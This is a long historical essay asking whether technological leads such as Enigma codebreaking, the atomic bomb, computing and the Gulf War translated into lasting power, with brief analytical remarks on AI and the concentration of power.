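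In 1914 the United States had the world's largest economy, but Germany had the stronger military. By Paul Kennedy's figures, the American army and navy had only 164,000 men, compared with 891,000 in Germany's. The United States raised an army of millions only after Congress declared war in 1917 and introduced conscription. German chemists had also found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which kept the German army supplied with explosives during the war after the British blockade cut off nitrates from Chile.

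## Codebreaking and the atomic bomb, 1939–1949

During the Second World War, the British and American governments recruited large numbers of scientists and mathematicians to work on intelligence and weapons. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, read much of Germany's secret radio traffic. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, produced a weapon that no other country had for four years. In both cases a government chose the problem, paid the staff and owned the results, so it had much firmer control over them than anyone had over the inventions of the Industrial Revolution.

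### How Bletchley Park read Enigma

German forces enciphered most of their important radio messages on Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter with another by passing a current through a set of wheels. The wheels turned with every letter, so the same letter came out differently each time. The receiver needed a machine with the same settings, which changed daily. There were so many possible settings that German experts thought an enemy could not find the right one while the message was still useful.

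Polish mathematicians had worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma machine before the war and built a device to search for its settings. At Bletchley, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a much more powerful one, the bombe. An analyst guessed that a message contained a stock phrase, such as the German for "weather forecast", and lined the phrase up with the enciphered letters. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so the analyst could discard any position where a letter in the phrase lined up with the same letter in the message. The bombe then ran through the wheel positions and stopped at those that did not contradict the guess, and staff tested each one. Once they had the day's settings for one German network, they could read everything else that network sent until midnight.

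The Germans sometimes had about fifty such networks running at once, each with its own settings, according to *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993), a talk by Harry Hinsley, a historian who had worked at Bletchley. Ultra was the codename for intelligence from the more important decrypts. A few brilliant people could find a method, but using it on that many networks every day took an organisation. Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to 7,000 at the start of 1944. By 1945 it had nearly 10,000, three-quarters of them women, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*. The staff intercepted signals, indexed names, ran machines and sent the results to commanders. The first bombe started work in March 1940. By the end of the war there were 211, run and maintained by 1,939 people, according to *Historical background*, an edited version of a secret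 report from 1945.

Mathematics and machines were still not enough to read the German navy's Enigma regularly, because it had extra wheels and more careful operators. Bletchley managed this only after the Royal Navy captured a machine and its instructions from the submarine U-110 in May 1941. British engineers built Colossus, an early electronic computer, to break an even harder cipher used by the German high command. Output rose from 30,000 to 90,000 decrypts a month.

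This advantage would have disappeared if the Germans had noticed it and changed their ciphers. The British therefore told few people about Ultra, much as a company has since tried restricting access to AI models that are good at hacking. The British also staged other explanations for their success. Before attacking a supply ship in the Mediterranean, they sent an aircraft or submarine to "find" it and let the enemy overhear the sighting report. Hinsley said the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25.

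### Convoys and U-boats

Britain depended on convoys of ships from North America for food, fuel and weapons. German submarines, or U-boats, hunted the convoys by forming long lines across their likely routes. Headquarters in France directed the boats by radio, so anyone who could read the messages knew roughly where the lines were and could send convoys around them.

U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941. The average fell to 120,000 tons in the second half of the year, after naval Enigma was broken, even though more U-boats were in service. Hinsley (1992), an earlier lecture also called *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, cites a calculation that the decrypts saved about 350 ships in this period. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) includes figures from the German naval historian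 Jürgen Rohwer for how many North Atlantic convoys the U-boats found.

| Period | Allied reading of U-boat signals | Convoys found by U-boats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | Mostly without delay | 4 |
| Later 1941 | With short delays | 18 |
| July–December 1942 | None, after a change of cipher | 34 |
| January 1943 | Often without delay | 20 |

Only slightly more U-boats were on the route in late 1942 than in late 1941, so the difference between those periods is good evidence that decrypts helped convoys escape. The test is imperfect because German codebreakers were also reading some Allied orders to convoys, and more of them in 1942, which would have helped the U-boats even if nothing had changed at Bletchley.

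By March 1943 there were too many U-boats on the route for convoys to avoid. In the first twenty days of that month they sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. The Allies then used decrypts to find the U-boats and attacked them with better radar, long-range aircraft and small aircraft carriers. Germany withdrew its U-boats from the North Atlantic in May. Rohwer ranked decrypts first among the causes of this victory. But according to the summary in *Derek Law's Bibliography*, the historian W. J. R. Gardner saw Ultra as only one part of a complicated campaign and "very occasionally crucial". The case for Ultra's importance is stronger for 1941, when Britain had few other defences against U-boats.

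### Hinsley's estimate

Hinsley thought Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He reasoned that without it, Germany's General Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, because the British could not have sunk so many of his supply ships. The U-boats would have done much more damage, and the Allies could not have invaded France until 1946 at the earliest. By then Germany would have finished its coastal defences, so the advance to Berlin would have been slower too.

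Hinsley did not think that Ultra had won the war. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and the Soviet Union and the United States then joined the fighting. He sometimes gave lower estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* quotes his view that without it the war would certainly have lasted one more year and perhaps two. John Ferris, who wrote an official history of Britain's signals intelligence agency, told the BBC in *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that Bletchley hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as some have claimed.

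The atomic bomb is a major problem for the longer estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war. When a listener raised it in 1993, Hinsley agreed that the Allies might well have dropped the bomb on Germany if it had still been fighting. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the first bombs were ready that summer, so if they had also ended the war in Europe, Ultra would have shortened it by only a few months. Hinsley's estimate also concentrates on the western Allies, although most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union. If Soviet troops would have reached Berlin in 1945 anyway, a later invasion of France might have changed who occupied western Germany more than it changed the date of victory. An estimate of about one year seems easier to defend than one of four.

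### The loss of Crete

In May 1941 decrypts gave General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defence of Crete, the German plan for an airborne invasion. The Germans landed on 20 May and still took the island in less than two weeks. Stuart Milner-Barry, a senior codebreaker, remembered the defeat as "the greatest disappointment of the war" (Max Hastings, quoted in Milan, 2016, *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete*).

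The military historian John Keegan used Crete as one of his main cases in *Intelligence in War* (2003), where he argued that knowledge cannot stop an attack unless its holder also has "objective force" (quoted in Applied Abstractions, *Military intelligence*, 2007). Many of the defenders had just escaped from Greece without their heavy weapons, and the garrison had almost no air cover. A British planner had warned in April that holding Crete without adequate land, sea and air forces would be "a dangerous commitment", according to the official history published online by NZETC.

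But the defenders had more men than the Germans. They lost the island largely because a New Zealand battalion withdrew from a hill above Maleme airfield on the first night, which let German transport planes land reinforcements there. Freyberg also expected an attack from the sea and had kept troops near the coast. An article in The Spectator (1991) blames the secrecy rules. Commanders were not allowed to act on Ultra alone, so Freyberg's superior had to forbid him to use what he had learned. If that is right, the precautions that protected Bletchley's work elsewhere made it much less useful on Crete. The warning still had some value, because the invaders lost so many men that Hitler never again ordered a large airborne invasion.

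Few historians dispute Keegan's basic point. Warner, in *Intelligence in War*, a review of the book, could not think of any historian of intelligence who did. The strategist Edward Luttwak (2004), in *A fight between spies and might*, thought that Keegan had still made too little of intelligence, above all in the Atlantic, where a destroyer with information on where to look could do more than a hundred without it. These views are compatible, because decrypts were most useful where a commander had ships or aircraft and was free to send them, and of very little use without either.

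### Factories for the atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that uranium might make an explosive. The hard part was getting the material, because less than 1 per cent of natural uranium works in a bomb and no ordinary chemical process can separate it from the rest. The alternative was plutonium, which had to be made in nuclear reactors. The Americans separated uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, while scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs.

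Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending up to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time.

| Part of the project | Cost ($ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium) | 1,188 | 63 |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21 |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4 |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4 |
| Materials, heavy water plants and overheads | 167 | 9 |

More than four-fifths of the $1.9 billion went to the two production sites, and the workforce was just as concentrated there. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein reports that employment peaked at 125,310, with at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos and related sites. Turnover was high, with a fifth of Hanford's construction workers leaving each month, so Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by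 August 1945, or one American in every 250.

The scientists were essential, since without them nobody would have known what to build, but these figures show that they also needed a huge industrial effort behind them. Germany had excellent nuclear physicists, but in 1942 its army decided against a large programme. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Britain then moved most of its effort to North America because it could not spare the factories in wartime. The United States could afford to build two kinds of plant at once without knowing whether either would work. The whole project cost less than 1 per cent of the country's war spending.

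### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still argue over how much the surrender was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union, which declared war on Japan on 8 August. For the next four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

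For most of that time the United States had few atomic bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that it had 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None of the 50 was assembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. Only about thirty bombers could carry them. The government kept these numbers so secret that foreign leaders may have overestimated them, which would have made the bomb more useful as a threat than as a weapon.

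American diplomats gained little from the bomb. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that it would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own research while the Americans still had a monopoly. The plan failed in the Security Council after the Soviet Union and Poland abstained on it in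 December.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to Britain, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. American and British transport planes supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American monopoly on atomic bombs had not deterred Stalin from starting the blockade, but it may have deterred him from shooting down the transport planes. He may also have wanted to avoid a war anyway, so soon after the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the last one.

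Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy the nuclear plants of any country that was not a firm ally. Bertrand Russell, whose theory held that any form of power could be converted into others, argued that the Americans should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Truman never adopted such a policy. Many Americans found starting a war repugnant, and a quick victory was doubtful. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. The first country to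 build the bomb therefore did not have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency, who had not yet learned of the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had passed on a detailed description, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently gave away some of the same secrets.

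David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building the bomb. It could not save more because the Soviet government still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. Wellerstein mentions estimates that this work took about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the American project had hired by the end of 1946. The need for factories, which had kept Germany and Britain from building a bomb during the war, probably protected the American monopoly for longer than secrecy did. The United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union for years after the monopoly ended.

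### Do nuclear weapons help states to make threats?

Four years and one rival are too little evidence to settle whether nuclear weapons bring political power. *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines 210 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change what it was doing, for example by giving up territory. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for threats by other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but bad for extracting concessions. A bomb would ruin the territory its owner wants, and using it over a limited dispute would bring so much condemnation that the target can reasonably doubt the threat.

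Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with more of them achieved its main goals over half the time, compared with less than a fifth for the side with fewer. He argues that this is because leaders in a nuclear crisis compete in taking risks, and the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more of them.

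The studies measure different things. Kroenig counted a state as successful if it protected what it already had, so some of his victories are what Sechser and Fuhrmann would call deterrence. He also had only 20 crises, and the United States, which usually had more warheads than its opponent, usually had other advantages too. Sechser and Fuhrmann's raw percentages could be misleading because, if weak states give in to a nuclear power before it makes any threat, only the stubborn ones appear in the data. Kroenig left out crises in which only one side had the bomb, so his results provide little evidence about a monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence is more relevant to that question, and it fits what happened in Berlin.

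### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The physicist Leo Szilard helped to start the American bomb project by drafting the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By 1945 Germany was beaten, and Szilard and some of his colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory wanted a say in what happened next.

In June seven of them, under the chemist and physicist James Franck, sent the government a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed showing the bomb to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island. Otherwise, they argued, the United States would lose the trust it needed for an agreement on international control, and other countries might catch up in "three or four years". This forecast proved much more accurate than that of Groves, who spoke of up to twenty years.

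A government panel of four scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reported that they could think of no demonstration of the bomb likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems that the bomb raised. In July Szilard collected 70 signatures, including his own, on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender in detail and had refused them. The petition went through Groves, who held it until 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it.

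Szilard did not speak for all the scientists. When the laboratory polled 150 of its staff that month, the most popular choice, with 46 per cent, was a limited military strike on Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Even if the scientists had agreed, they had little to bargain with, because the plants were running, the design was finished, and the army had the bombs. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, but his departure did not slow the project. Fuchs and Hall affected American power more than Szilard did, because one person could give the knowledge away but could not stop others from using it.

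Scientists had more success after the war, when their lobbying helped persuade Congress to pass a 1946 law putting nuclear research under a civilian commission. The law also stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb, so Britain had to develop its own, which it first tested in 1952. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

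## Computing in the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States, 1960–2000

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American atomic bomb four years after the original, but it never caught up in computing, although it had many able mathematicians and engineers. In 1939 the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented linear programming, a method for dividing scarce materials among competing uses, some years before Americans developed it independently. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had an electronic computer working by 1951. His later BESM-6 came close to the best Western machines, according to The Digital Antiquarian, but Soviet factories built only about 350 of them in twenty years.

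An atomic bomb program makes a small number of bombs for one customer, the government, whereas computers add much to a country's output only when thousands of factories, banks and offices use them. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 computers and the United States had 62,500.

### Copying the IBM System/360

Most Soviet computers could not run one another's programs. IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, a family of machines announced in 1964. A program written for one model would run on any other with enough speed and memory. The Soviet government decided to copy the family under the name Ryad, Russian for "series". The official history dated the decision to December 1969, but Holland (1974) wrote in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* that a senior official had leaked it at least five years earlier.

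Kuzminskiy (2023) describes a 1969 state commission that heard a proposal to follow the British firm ICL instead of IBM, and notes that the early Ryad machines were slower than the BESM-6. But copying IBM was expected to save years of design work and give Soviet users access to IBM's large library of programs.

CIA analysts thought the idea was sound, but their secret report, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), put the programme at least three years behind schedule. A Soviet planning official had spoken of making 12,000 to 15,000 modern computers between 1971 and 1975, but the analysts expected only a few hundred Ryads in 1975. Soviet engineers could inspect IBM machines, some of which had reached Eastern Europe legally, but this did not teach them how to make thousands of their own. To build 3,000 small Ryads a year, they would have needed 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. Soviet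 factories made 30 to 40 million in 1972, and makers of military equipment wanted them too. The engineers would also have needed 10,000 magnetic disc units, and the country made almost none.

The Minsk-32, a common Soviet data-processing computer, ran for an average of 20 hours before it failed, while American machines could run for several hundred. Soviet customers also had to write much of their own software, which American manufacturers supplied with their computers. Even computers of the same model often differed so much that one factory could not use another's programs. Many universities that trained programmers had no computer.

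By the time of the CIA report, IBM had replaced the System/360 with a better series. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) still judged Ryad backward by Western and Japanese standards, though of considerable economic importance. Copying meant starting late, but shortages of parts, software and trained staff would also have held back a Soviet design, as the small number of BESM-6s suggests.

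### Glushkov's network

On 1 October 1970 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, to pay for a national computer network, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. The United States had started ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, a year earlier. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, OGAS, unlike ARPANET, was meant to make central planning faster, using computer models in place of market prices and perhaps introducing electronic money.

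The Politburo did not fund the full network. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, the main opponents were the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee, which feared losing influence. Factories and ministries later installed their own systems, many of which could not exchange data.

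In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) blames this kind of rivalry for the failure of all the Soviet network projects between 1959 and 1989, and credits ARPANET to well-managed public subsidies and cooperation between researchers. His conference paper *The Soviet Internet* (2016) rejects technological backwardness as an explanation because the Soviet armed forces had working networks.

The military networks show that Soviet engineers could connect computers, but OGAS, the civilian network Glushkov proposed, would also have needed thousands of them. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) reports that all of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The Moscow institute responsible for computerised planning got its first computer in 1967 and put it in a local high school because it had no building of its own. Its first network consisted of two machines.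 Even if OGAS had been finished, it would have depended on figures from factory managers, who had reason to understate what they could produce because a high figure one year meant a higher target the next.

American officials had feared that the Soviet Union would pull ahead. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics, the science of control and communication, would bring "a tremendous advantage", and that if Americans went on neglecting the subject, "we are finished". CIA analysts had mistaken the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists for government policy. The press listened to the scientists and the Party's programme included their ideas, but the scientists could not make a ministry give up control of its own data.

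### Japan's challenge

Japan had the factories, reliable components and civilian customers that the Soviet Union lacked. By the late 1980s its companies made about half the world's computer chips and led in televisions and video recorders. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. A draft of *The 1990s in Japan* (Hayashi and Prescott, 2000) showed Japanese output per person rising from 58 per cent of the American level in 1970 to 86 per cent in 1991. By 1999 it had fallen to 74 per cent.

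The published version of *The 1990s in Japan* (Hayashi and Prescott, 2002) attributes the reversal to slower productivity growth. Total factor productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1983 and 1991 but by 0.2 per cent a year for the rest of the 1990s. Over nine years, with the same workers and machines, the earlier rate would have raised output by about 24 per cent and the later rate by about 2 per cent.

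Jeffrey Ding's theory stresses the wide use of technologies over leadership in new industries, and he sees Japan as a good example of why. He told The Wire China that Japan won a commanding share of the new electronics markets but fell far behind the United States in computerisation. Japanese retailers, banks and other service firms, which employed far more people than the chip factories, were slower to benefit from computers than their American counterparts.

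The other obvious possible cause of the slump is the crash in asset prices. Tokyo share prices fell by more than 60 per cent between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, and land prices fell too. Banks had lent heavily against land, so the crash might have left them unable to finance good projects. Hayashi and Prescott looked for signs of this and found few. Companies had other sources of money. In the late 1990s even small firms had cash and similar assets worth about 40 per cent of their capital stock, and their own profits more than covered their investment. Regional growth was only weakly related to changes in bank lending. Credit may have been short in 1997 and 1998, but the slump had begun years earlier.

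Their evidence makes a simple shortage of loans unlikely, but a crash can damage productivity in other ways. In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008), Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap found that banks kept insolvent firms alive to avoid admitting losses, and that industries with more of these "zombie" firms had lower productivity. Productivity also appears to fall in any slump when companies keep workers and machines they are not fully using. Hayashi and Prescott took the fall in productivity as given, so their result is compatible with both the crash and Ding's theory.

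The crash is the more likely cause of the original slowdown. Japan fell behind in 1992, but American productivity did not speed up until about 1995, so missing a computer boom cannot have been the cause. Slow adoption of computers is a better explanation of why Japan did not recover. Betts, an economist at the University of Southern California, ranks Japan seventeenth among the twenty richest developed countries by output per working-age person in 2018, one place lower than in 1990. A crash alone is unlikely to have done so much damage for so long.

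Japan also had only half as many people as the United States. Its output per person was 86 per cent of the American level, so its economy was about 42 per cent as large. To match the American economy, each Japanese person would have had to produce twice as much as an American. Japan relied on the United States for its defence and many of its export sales. In 1986, when its chip makers were at their strongest, its government accepted an agreement that limited their price-cutting and encouraged Japanese firms to buy foreign chips.

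### The American productivity delay

American companies bought computers for decades before the results appeared in national statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour outside farming had grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973, but it grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004.

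Part of the delay arose because computers were a small share of the capital that businesses used. If income from computers is 1 per cent of national income and the stock of computers grows by 20 per cent in a year, that growth adds only about 0.2 per cent to output. In the early 1990s computers still made up only about 2 per cent of the value of American business equipment and buildings.

Firms also had to reorganise, as factory owners had done when they replaced shafts and belts with electric motors. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the extra output of firms that bought computers roughly matched what the computers cost. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large. They think the gains grew because firms were also investing in training and new ways of working, which took time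 to raise output. A supermarket chain, for example, gains little from scanning its goods until it uses the sales data to decide what each shop orders.

A comparison of firms in Britain supports their explanation. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) found that American-owned businesses there got more output from their computers than businesses with other foreign owners. British workplaces also got more from their computers after American companies took them over. All these firms could buy the same computers and hire from the same population, so the American advantage probably came from how the firms were managed.

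The Cato Institute's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* reports that industries producing information technology made up only 2.5 per cent of American output but accounted for most of the growth in total factor productivity after the slowdown of the 1970s. This is weaker evidence for leading-sector theory, and against Ding, than it appears, because total factor productivity leaves out growth that comes from having more equipment and so understates what users gained. When chip makers improved their product, the gain counted as productivity, but when a bank processed more cheques because it had bought a lot of cheap computers, much of the gain counted as investment.

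### The Gulf War and the battle of 73 Easting

The Soviet Union dissolved before computers transformed American productivity, but its generals had already seen the military danger of lagging in computing. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, complained to the American journalist Leslie Gelb that his defence ministry did not even have a computer in every office.

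In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army, which had mostly Soviet equipment, out of Kuwait. The coalition had guided bombs, satellite navigation and tanks with thermal sights, which detect heat and so work at night and through dust. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) puts coalition losses at 240 killed out of 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967 was more than ten times as high. Even the most accurate published forecast of coalition casualties was three times too high. Many American officers and analysts concluded that information technology had caused a "revolution in military affairs".

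Biddle, a defence analyst, thought that better technology alone did not explain the American victory in the 1991 Gulf War. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and some of the best Iraqi units fought back. American marines using 1960s tanks without thermal sights lost fewer tanks than the army did with its modern ones. At an American training centre in California, the resident unit nearly always beat visiting units that had better tanks, because it made very few mistakes.

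Iraqi incompetence alone could not explain the result either. Other badly trained armies had lost to skilled ones, but the winners had always suffered heavier losses. Biddle argued that modern weapons had made mistakes much more damaging. In a sandstorm on 26 February, three company-sized American cavalry troops destroyed an Iraqi brigade near a map line called 73 Easting and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which stopped no shells and made the tanks easier to spot on the flat desert. Their lookouts gave no warning. After weeks of bombing, some crews mistook the first explosions for an air raid and left their tanks for shelters.

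The American army and a research institute had reconstructed the battle minute by minute on a computer, so analysts could change one factor and rerun it.

| Change to the battle | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but do not dig in | About 2 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
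| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Against a defender who made neither mistake, the Americans lost over 70 per cent of their vehicles despite their technology. A single Iraqi mistake was enough to make the battle one-sided again. The Americans also needed skill, since they lost more than ten times as many vehicles when their advance was poorly organised.

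As Biddle acknowledges, a simulation is not a real battle, and this one tested two mistakes in one engagement on open desert. It is also hard to show that the Iraqis were no worse than, for example, the Egyptians in 1967. But the performance of the marines and of the training-centre team supports the same conclusion independently of the simulation. If Biddle is right, a country that buys advanced weapons gains a great deal against unskilled enemies but much less against skilled ones.

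Other governments did not always draw this lesson. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) says that Chinese military documents mention the need for better personnel but mainly stress joint operations and the supposed revolution in technology. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* says that later campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the American belief that air power could achieve the country's goals, although local ground forces also fought in both. The failed intervention in Somalia in 1993 did little to weaken that belief.

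### The "information edge"

The Gulf War restored Kuwait's independence but left Saddam Hussein in power in Iraq. In *America's Information Edge*, Nye and Owens (1996) expected information technology to bring more lasting political influence. Joseph Nye was a political scientist at Harvard, and Admiral William Owens had just retired as the second-ranking officer in the American armed forces. They predicted that the country best able to lead the information revolution would be "more powerful than any other", and that for the foreseeable future that country would be the United States.

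During the Cold War, allies accepted American leadership partly because American nuclear weapons protected them. Nye and Owens thought the United States could now offer an "information umbrella" instead. It would share what its satellites and sensors detected, and allies would follow its lead to keep receiving the information. They also expected American broadcasting and the internet to make democracy and free markets more attractive abroad.

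The commercial and military parts of the forecast have proved fairly accurate. American companies came to own most of the world's leading search engines, operating systems and social networks. The United States also shared intelligence in much the way Nye and Owens expected. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials showed their allies intelligence about the plan, and they later helped Ukrainian forces find targets.

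Their political hopes have fared worse. American forces overthrew the governments of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 within weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021. Drones that can find a column of tanks cannot make villagers trust a new government, which is the kind of limit on the scope of power that David Baldwin described after the Vietnam War. The Chinese government blocked many foreign websites, and Chinese companies built their own services for users in China. In 2016 Russian operatives used American social networks to try to influence an American election. In *The Future of Power* (2011), Nye himself put more emphasis on how information technology was moving power away from governments altogether.

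### Control of network hubs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a more coercive use of networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Suppose 100 banks want to send one another payment instructions. Connecting every pair takes 4,950 links, but connecting each bank to a shared hub takes only 100. New banks join the hub the others already use, so it keeps growing. A government with legal power over the hub can read the messages that pass through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that one guard could watch every inmate. The government can also cut a user off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

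Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between thousands of banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the American Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records, some of which were on computers in Virginia, and searched them for terrorists' payments. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and on the orders of the European Union, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half in about two years, and in 2015 its government accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The disconnection was one of several sanctions, including a European ban on Iranian oil, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

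American power over SWIFT came from the system's wide use and most international banks' need for dollars, not from superior software. Competent programmers could build another messaging system, but a bank gains little by joining one that few others use. The internet better supports the claim that cognitive capability brings power. American companies built popular services first, so foreigners' emails and files ended up on the companies' computers, where American intelligence agencies could legally demand them. A technical lead can thus create a hub that may keep its users after rivals have learned to copy the technology. American export controls on AI chips, which began in 2022, rely on similar chokepoints in the supply of chips and the machines that make them.

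Farrell and Newman add that a government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory. It also has to consider how its targets will respond. Russia began building its own payment-messaging system after it was threatened with disconnection from SWIFT in 2014, and China launched an international payment system in 2015. Both remained much smaller than SWIFT. Western governments had several large Russian banks disconnected from SWIFT in 2022, but Russia still found buyers for its oil and continued the war in Ukraine.

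## Rulers' dependence on soldiers, workers and taxpayers

Access to SWIFT's records gave the American government power over foreign banks. Cognitive capability could also change how much power a government has over its own people. The argument starts from a complement that every ruler has needed, the cooperation of ordinary people. Rulers have usually shared power when they needed many people to work, pay taxes or fight. AI and robots could do much of that work instead, and whoever controls the AI would then need the people less and could concede less to them.

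Only the first premise can be tested directly against history, and it combines two easily confused ideas. Rulers may make concessions because they need people or because they fear them.

### War, taxes and concessions

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) compared the founders of European states to gangsters running a protection racket. A lord who won a war gained territory, but had to extract men, food and money from its inhabitants to win the next war. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live off their own property and to tax only for war. Taxes rose in each big war and rarely fell back to their earlier level. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income. Kings also borrowed, and by 1715 the French crown owed about eighteen years' revenue.

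Tilly argued that when ordinary people resisted these demands vigorously, rulers gave them guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. Popular resistance achieved much more when part of the ruling class joined in. The English Revolution of 1640 changed political institutions far more than any Tudor rebellion because many of the gentry turned against the king. Bankers and merchants also had more bargaining power than peasants because they lent rulers money and collected many of the taxes.

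Rulers who needed people did not always bargain with them. Prussia's rulers wanted an army as big as those of their larger neighbours, and they built a huge bureaucracy to raise it from a small population. This produced a militarised society rather than a strong parliament.

Tilly noted that many new states in the twentieth century got their weapons and military training from the United States or the Soviet Union, so their rulers never had to bargain with their subjects for them. He thought this was why the army overshadowed every other organisation in such countries, and why officers were so tempted to seize power. A government that bought an automated army from a company might be in a similar position, although it would depend on the company.

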